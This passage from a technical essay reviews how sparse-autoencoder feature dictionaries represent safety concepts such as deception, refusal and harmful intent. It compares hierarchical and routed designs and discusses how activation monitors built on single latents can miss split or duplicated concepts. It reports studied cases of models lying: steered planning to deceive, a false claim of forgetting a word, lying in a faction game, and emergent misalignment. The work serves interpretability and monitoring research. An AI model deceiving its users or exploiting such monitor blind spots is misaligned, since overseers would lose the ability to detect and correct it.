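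On Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 of about 30,700 latents received parents, and 1,670 of those (23.55 per cent) received more than one. The share with more than one parent was 24.8 per cent on biomedical text and 32.8 per cent on a small Qwen model. In one example, a latent for appellants in court cases had three parents: one for legal appeals, one for the words "appeal" and "appellant", and one for parties to a lawsuit. The three together predicted 55 per cent of its contribution, while the best single parent predicted 25 per cent, so a tree, which allows each latent only one parent, would have lost more than half of the predicted contribution.

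I'm not sure these figures show that the model itself organises concepts this way. When all three parents fired, the appellant latent fired 98.7 per cent of the time, so it behaves much like a label for their combination. Leask had already found that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of latents from smaller ones. One would expect such combinations to have multiple parents whether or not the model itself has a corresponding concept.

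The links are also looser than the word "parent" implies, because the parents need to be jointly active on only 40 per cent of the child's activations. The appellant latent's parents were jointly active on 91 per cent of its activations, but a deceit latent could count as a parent of a test-rigging latent and be inactive on half of that child's activations.

### Why the rankings disagree

Shen and colleagues compared the AG-SAE with several other designs on Gemma-2-2B. One of these was HSAE, a 2026 design by Luo and colleagues that is unrelated to the H-SAE. HSAE links separate dictionaries of increasing size, gives each latent at most one parent in the next smaller dictionary, and trains the children's contributions to add up to the parent's. The middle columns of the table below give the percentage of single-parent links that passed each test.

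| Design | Absorption (%) | Parent predicts child | Child adds information | Meanings fit | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9.16 | 99.75 | 97.00 | 76.88 | 69.56 |
| HSAE | 10.24 | 92.88 | 92.13 | 56.88 | 51.13 |
| Flat, links found afterwards | 51.39 | 71.50 | 75.50 | 69.13 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka, one parent each | 12.71 | 48.25 | 54.50 | 24.25 | 22.38 |
| Tree SAE | 5.11 | 24.63 | 24.13 | 23.25 | 18.75 |

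The Tree SAE, which leads on its own hierarchy measure, has the lowest absorption here and also the fewest valid links. (The last column includes links with several parents for the AG-SAE and the flat dictionaries. With single parents only, the AG-SAE's figure works out at 74 per cent.)

Gating partly explains the Tree SAE's low absorption. If a gate silences the specific latent along with the general one, the concept goes undetected, but there is no absorbing latent to count. This probably happened often. The Tree SAE could activate 50 latents per token, 34 at the top level, which has no gate, and 16 at lower levels, but it averaged only 40.84. Gating must therefore have removed about 9 of the 16, so the parent was silent in more than half of the cases where the encoder selected a lower-level latent.

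Shen and colleagues say that the lower L0 gave the Tree SAE an advantage on absorption. I would expect the opposite in flat dictionaries, since Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents miss more tokens at low L0.

The test of whether a parent predicts its child has its own bias. It measures how much of the child's contribution to the reconstruction can be reproduced by rescaling the parent's. In the test-rigging example, where the activation is $p + c$, we assume that the probe in Cao and colleagues' measure finds this direction.

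| Dictionary | Child's direction | Parent fires | Share of child predicted | Cao and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hierarchy | $c$ | yes | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fused child, parent active | $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | yes | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Absorption | $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | no | 0 | 0.71 |

A clean hierarchy, where the child stores only what the parent leaves out, fails the prediction test completely, while a child that repeats its parent's direction passes. Cao and colleagues' score depends only on directions, so it is the same in all three rows and can't rule out absorption without the co-activation test.

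Tree SAEs come close to the clean case, with parent and child directions nearly orthogonal. In the GPT-2 experiments, their average absolute cosine was 0.044, so the parent direction would account for about 0.2 per cent of the child direction's squared length. When parent and child are in different dictionaries, it is normal for a fused child to be active alongside its parent, because each dictionary reconstructs the whole input by itself. The AG-SAE, HSAE and flat baseline all work this way, and they have the three highest prediction scores. They also have about 50 active latents in each of four dictionaries, or 200 per token, so a parent and child in different dictionaries don't compete for a place among the active latents.

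This bias doesn't explain the other two columns. A clean child should add information because it holds only what its parent lacks, yet three quarters of the Tree SAE's links failed that test too. They also did badly when a language model judged whether the child's meaning was a special case of the parent's. The Tree SAE reassigns dead children to where the error is large, regardless of meaning, which may explain these failures. It may also have trained worse on Gemma than on GPT-2, since Cao and colleagues recommend extra measures against dead latents on Gemma.

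The percentages also favour methods that keep only the links most likely to be valid. The AG-SAE keeps a link only if it passes tests very similar to those in the table, run on separate data, and it leaves most latents without a parent. HSAE gives parents to 80 per cent of the latents below its top level, or about 22,900 links. If 51 per cent of these are valid, HSAE has around 11,700 valid links, compared with roughly 5,100 latents with valid parents in the AG-SAE. The Tree SAE has at most 28,672 links, of which at most about 5,400 are valid, so it could have as many as the AG-SAE.

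Someone who follows a single link from a known deceit latent would prefer the AG-SAE, because that link needs to be correct. An auditor who wants to find every kind of deceit below a general latent, and can discard incorrect links by hand, might do better with HSAE.

### Steering with one latent

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a better-organised dictionary gives better control over the model, again using first letters. For each letter, they found the leading latent, added or removed it on 416 new prompts, and measured the change in the correct letter's logit, a raw score the model uses to compute next-token probabilities.

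Removing the leading latent lowered the score by 3.91 logits in the AG-SAE and 3.23 in flat SAEs. Adding it raised the score by 4.79 logits in the AG-SAE and 4.22 in flat SAEs. Both effects were stronger in the AG-SAE for 21 of the 26 letters. Training the flat SAEs for longer didn't produce the same gain, so the extra steps alone can't explain it.

The advantage shrank from 21 per cent with one latent removed to 5 per cent with two and under 3 per cent with more. The flat dictionary therefore had nearly as much control over the letter, but that control was spread over two latents. For steering away from deceit, this would matter most to someone who had found only one of the two latents.

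Detection did not improve. The leading latent was active on 85.1 per cent of the prompts in both designs, which is surprising given how much less absorption the AG-SAE had in the other test. A monitor relying on that latent alone would have missed the letter on about 62 of the 416 prompts with either dictionary.

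## Deception, refusal and harmful requests in feature dictionaries

Suppose a routed dictionary stores a concept four times, and the router sends 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the concept's occurrences to the four copies. A detector that reads only the first copy finds 40 per cent of the occurrences, and switching that copy off leaves the concept in place for the other 60 per cent. A test could miss this if it used only inputs routed to the first copy, where the removal looks complete.

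Reading all four copies restores recall if their locations are known. Labelled examples are the obvious way to find them. With 29 examples drawn at random from the concept's occurrences, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one activates the smallest copy. But if the examples all come from English chat and the smallest copy handles code, adding more English chat examples will not reveal it.

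Monitoring four copies doesn't necessarily quadruple the false alarms. Only one sub-dictionary is active at a time, so if each copy fires wrongly on 1 in 1,000 of the harmless inputs its sub-dictionary receives, the four together fire wrongly on at most 1 in 1,000 inputs. In a flat dictionary, four narrow latents all run on every input, so their false alarms could add up to 4 in 1,000.

If a dictionary drops a concept, it contains no copies of that concept. A classifier trained on the raw activations may still detect the concept, but without using the dictionary.

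Research on deception, refusal and harmful requests has mainly used flat dictionaries. It gives some idea of whether an undivided dictionary represents each concept with one latent, several or none, but it can't show how a router would change that.

### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made an early large-scale search for safety-relevant latents. They trained three flat SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The paper's examples from the smallest dictionary include latents for secrecy, flattery and insecure code. Those from the largest include latents for manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time, scam emails and biological weapons.

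When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. The latent can therefore cause deception, but this experiment doesn't show whether it fires every time the model deceives someone.

Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred. The team checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency per token was about 1 divided by the number of live latents in the dictionary, or slightly lower.

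| Latents | Dead | Live | Even chance of a latent at about one occurrence in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but represents concepts only about 11 times rarer, because most of its latents are dead. By the same rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

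Lying in general is common in text, since novels and news reports often describe it, but the specific cases that a safety team cares about, such as a coding agent rigging its tests, are rare. A flat dictionary might therefore have a latent for lying but none for test-rigging. That would work well for a monitor, as long as the lying latent fired on the rigged tests.

A larger dictionary can also split a general latent into more specific ones. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the possibility that grouping fine-grained concepts about dishonesty differently would change some of its results, though the researchers had seen no sign of this.

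Other latents in the larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest, including a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. But a missing latent doesn't always mean missing information. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A monitor could combine latents for deceit and code in the same way, if its designer knew which ones to combine.

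The latent for insecure code is encouraging evidence that a single latent can represent a safety concept without splitting it. It fires on actual vulnerabilities, abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and even pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Ordinary code latents were less general. Those chosen for Python carried over to Java to some extent, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell.

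In one case study, researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which it can't do. They noticed a latent for inner conflict just before the false answer. Holding this latent at twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget it. Turning up a latent for honesty had the same effect. An auditor who searched only for labels that mention deception would have missed the inner-conflict latent.

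### Harmful intent and linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous text.

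A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training data. But these probes did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts.

No single latent represented harmful intent. The dictionary may have split the concept, or harmful intent may be a compound of simpler ideas (danger, violence, illegality) that the model never combines. Smith and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Comparing when the 20 latents fire would help decide between these explanations, because split latents would fire on different kinds of harmful request, whereas the parts of a compound would often fire together.

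The SAE had also lost some of the signal. The team trained linear probes on its reconstructions, which contain everything the latents jointly represent. These probes scored less than 0.002 below probes on the raw activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 below them for unfamiliar ones. The experiment is simple to repeat on a routed dictionary, and nobody would have to find a concept's latents to measure how much of the concept survives.

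Other comparisons reach similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs beat ordinary baselines on some datasets, but that adding them to a set of baselines did not consistently improve results. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness in such tasks. This warning is relevant to routed dictionaries, whose designers have judged them mainly by reconstruction. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the method, objects that most of these tests use clean labels and test data close to the training data, so they may understate what SAEs can do in practice.

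The number of labelled examples probably matters too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared latents with directions computed from the same few positive and negative prompts used to find the latents. Most of these directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latents succeeded. A dictionary may therefore be more useful to someone who has a few labelled examples of deception than to someone who has thousands.

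Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to contradict the DeepMind result. They trained one probe on raw activations and another on a few refusal latents, using plainly harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both on disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with. The probe on refusal latents scored an average of 0.86 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.75 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the probe on raw activations.

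But this test labelled disguised requests "harmless" because the model hadn't refused them. The probes had to predict refusal, so a probe that recognised the harm behind a disguise was marked wrong. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the share of these requests that the probe flagged as harmful.

| Model | Probe reads | Plainly harmful requests flagged | Disguised harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
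| Gemma 2 2B | Raw activations | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 88% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw activations | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 83% | 34% |

The probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in the disguised requests far better than the refusal latents did, which agrees with Smith and colleagues. The refusal latents were better at predicting what the model would do. These results are compatible because harm and refusal are different concepts, and a monitor built on one can fail badly at detecting the other.

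### Refusal as a core and a tail

In their main experiment, Yeo and colleagues picked the 20 latents that most influenced refusal for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents appeared in all seven lists for Gemma, and ten did for Llama. Yeo and colleagues interpret these shared latents as representing refusal itself and the others as representing kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs. The shared latents influenced refusal more than the category-specific ones did. Turning down the harm latents cut the activity of the refusal latents by about half, so recognising harm appears to contribute to refusal.

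Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extended the question to 11 categories. Besides harmful requests, these include incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. To get a direction for each category, they subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the average on that category's prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, while repeated samples from one category gave about 0.95 or more. In the simple model of split latents, a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to equal parts of a shared component and a specific one.

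Steering along any of the 11 directions had about the same effect on how often the model refused, but the wording differed. Some directions led to statements about safety, others to confusion about the question or reminders that the model isn't human.

To see whether the categories also shared latents, Joad and colleagues took each category and ranked all 16,384 latents of an SAE by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on benign ones, then kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists.

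This probably overstates the overlap. The ranking uses a single token position, and if fewer than 1,000 latents fire there more often on refused prompts, latents that never fire may fill the rest of each list. Those would tend to be the same in every category. Ten of the 11 categories also use the same pool of benign prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. The ten highest-ranked latents, which the researchers used for steering, are a better guide to the overlap. Some recur across categories, and others are specific to one domain or style of refusal.

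Their labels can mislead anyone who builds a monitor by searching descriptions. A language model labelled each latent from the prompts that activated it most. One latent received a label about missing input or external content when the prompts came from a mixture of all the datasets. The same latent was labelled "malware and doxxing requests" when the prompts were only about crime, and was labelled as translating or transcribing attached media when they were tasks that the model can't perform. The first and third labels suggest that it responds to requests that refer to absent material, which has little to do with malware. A latent can thus seem specific to a safety concept because the prompts used to label it were all about that concept.

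*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a single latent for steering refusal in each of two small Qwen3 models. The method tests every candidate latent and keeps only the most effective one, so it would return one latent even if several represented refusal.

Searching for copies by checking which latents fire can also miss some. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found redundant refusal latents that stay inactive until others stop firing. About two thirds of the latents they identified as necessary in Gemma 2 2B, and a slightly larger share in Llama 3.1 8B, were among those that could be inactive at first. In the four-copies example, such a latent would be like a fifth copy that no labelled example activates because the other four already fire.

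The comparison with duplication holds only partly. Many of the silent latents are in later layers than the ones they replace, so the redundancy is at least partly in the language model itself, and a perfect dictionary at each layer would still show it. Most of the latents that Prakash and colleagues identified also had descriptions about program code and punctuation, so it is doubtful that they all represent refusal.

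### Latents for deception

Results for deception depend heavily on how the researchers produced it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares instructions to answer truthfully with instructions to deceive. A few SAE latents were active under one kind of instruction and mostly inactive under the other. Of the pairs of latents that differed most, one pair in a middle layer was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one pair in a later layer almost only under deceptive ones.

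Very few latents appear to represent deception. However, the input includes the deceptive instructions, so these latents may be responding to the instructions. A monitor needs latents that activate when the model deceives someone without being told to.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) comes closer to that situation. It uses a game in which Llama 3.3 70B has a reason to lie about its faction. The researchers searched an SAE for latents whose automatic labels mention deception, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Strengthening or weakening these latents never stopped the model from lying.

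The paper suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the dictionary doesn't capture the mechanism. Splitting could produce the same result, since turning down one latent leaves the others in place. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing a linear probe for lying on the raw activations with one on the SAE's reconstructions would at least show whether the dictionary had lost the concept.

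*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested detection directly on several kinds of lie told by Gemma 2 27B. On most of the datasets, probes on SAE latents from one layer did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly worse. The main exception was a set of lies told under pressure to cause harm, where the latents improved some of the scores. So this dictionary preserved most of the signal for lying. But the probes could combine many latents, so the result doesn't show how well any single latent would detect lies. Smith and colleagues mention similar work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

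The best candidate for a single latent with wide influence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example. One latent steered the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other. In the pretraining data, it fired most on quotations from morally questionable characters. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" latent because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

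A latent like this could warn of many kinds of misbehaviour at once, but it is a poor substitute for a deceit latent. It might not activate when a model politely but falsely tells a customer that a refund has gone through, because the model needn't resemble a villain in a novel.

### One concept in two models

Crosscoders, the SAEs that describe two models at once, show another way in which a safety concept can end up stored twice. Researchers use them to see what training has added to a model, for example when a company turns a base model into a chat assistant. For each latent $j$, they compare the lengths of its decoder directions in the two models with

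$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

Values near 1 mark a latent as chat-only, values near 0 as base-only, and values around 0.5 as shared. This classification also partitions the dictionary, but the researchers apply it after training, and every latent remains available for every input.

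In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways in which crosscoders can mislead. One, which they call latent decoupling, arises from the L1 penalty in the original crosscoders. For each latent, this penalty is its activation value times the sum of its two direction lengths. Suppose both models contain a concept at strength 1. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together also have a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, and they reconstruct both models equally well. The crosscoder may therefore store the concept twice, which makes it look as if chat training introduced the concept.

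The other fault arises when a concept is weaker in the base model. Let $a$ be its strength in one model and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The latent's best contribution $c$ to that model's reconstruction minimises $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives

$$c = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model contributes 0.75 to the chat model's reconstruction and nothing to the base model's. The concept is therefore missing from the base model's half of the dictionary, and the crosscoder classifies it as new to the chat model even though the base model already had it.

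Minder and colleagues tested for both faults by finding the scaling factor that makes each chat-only latent best fit the base model's activations, then dividing it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the latent is really new, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. Fitting the latent to the base model's reconstruction shows whether other latents represent the concept in the base model instead. Fitting it to the reconstruction error shows whether the crosscoder has dropped the concept.

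A crosscoder with an L1 penalty, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Most failed these tests. Some had a cosine similarity of 1 with a base-only latent, which makes them exact duplicates.

The remedy was BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. A duplicated concept takes up two of those activations, whereas a shared latent takes up one. A BatchTopK crosscoder with about the same number of active latents showed almost none of either fault. Its chat-only latents include one for false information and several for refusal, each of which responds most strongly to different triggers. This pattern fits the core and tail found in other dictionaries.

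A false "new" label could lead a safety team to conclude that fine-tuning had taught a model to deceive. The team might then retrain the model, even though the base model already had the same concept at the same strength. The remedy doesn't work for routed dictionaries. A Switch SAE already uses TopK and still stores duplicates, because an input can't use a copy in a sub-dictionary it isn't routed to.

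### What a router or hierarchy might change

None of the results above compares a flat dictionary with a routed or hierarchical one of the same size. The papers that introduced those designs tested them on first letters, verbs, several languages and general text. Matryoshka SAEs were better at erasing concepts, and a single AG-SAE latent gave stronger control over first letters. Neither finding involved deception or refusal, so the consequences of these designs for safety concepts are inferred.

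A router seems likely to copy refusal's shared latents. If it sorted inputs by topic, each part of a 16-part dictionary might have its own copy of the seven shared latents in Gemma, for a total of 112, while a latent for drugs would need only one or two copies. Someone who wanted to strengthen refusal would then have to find all 112.

There may be fewer copies, however, because refusal latents are most active at chat markers that are the same in every conversation. Yeo and colleagues found this activity at the markers that follow the user's request, and Smith and colleagues could detect harmful intent about as well from the marker that closes the user's turn as from the whole prompt. If a router sends all these markers to one sub-dictionary, a single copy of each refusal latent is enough. But the activations at those markers also contain information about the topic, so the router might still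 separate them. Counting the sub-dictionaries it uses there would show whether it does.

Unlike refusal, deception can appear anywhere in a model's answer, such as in a line of Python or in the middle of a German sentence. A router that assigns each token separately could send these cases to different sub-dictionaries. This suggests that partitioning is more likely to split or duplicate latents for deception than latents for refusal.

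In a nested dictionary, general refusal latents could lose their protection in the same way as a rare deceit latent. Model refusals are rare in ordinary web text, so an SAE trained on it might put these latents in the outermost level with the specific ones. Refusals are more common in chat transcripts, so training the SAE on those could move the general latents inward.

### More room for a rare concept

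A partition could also help if one of its dictionaries were trained on the text where a rare concept is most common. Suppose a kind of deceit occurs once in 100 million tokens of general text, and 90 per cent of the cases are in transcripts of coding agents, which make up one token in 1,000. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general dictionary needs about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of representing this deceit. Within the transcripts, the deceit occurs about once in 111,000 tokens, so a dictionary trained only on them would need about 111,000, roughly 900 times fewer. It would, however, miss the 10 per cent of cases that occur elsewhere.

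The saving depends on giving the domain more latents than its share of the data would justify. A Switch SAE with equal parts and an even load doesn't do this. In a dictionary with 16 parts, a concept confined to one region is 16 times as common there, but the region has only a sixteenth of the latents, so the concept has no better chance of getting a latent than in a flat dictionary. Load balancing would also fill the transcript region with other text until it held a sixteenth of all tokens. To get the saving, a designer would have to choose the domain in advance and exempt it from load balancing.

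The frequency rule may not apply to concepts like deceit. It comes from single words in one model, and deceit is much less clearly defined than a chemical element.

Smith and colleagues' attempts to improve their SAEs give some direct evidence. Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe. The best single latent also improved significantly, which suggests that more relevant data helped the dictionary represent harmful intent. Re-randomising some of the latents before fine-tuning, to free them for chat-specific concepts, made no clear difference. Neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, even with repeats. Smith and colleagues caution that noise could have hidden modest effects. Still, harmful intent was not rare in the data for that last experiment, and no latent in the dictionary matched the linear probe.
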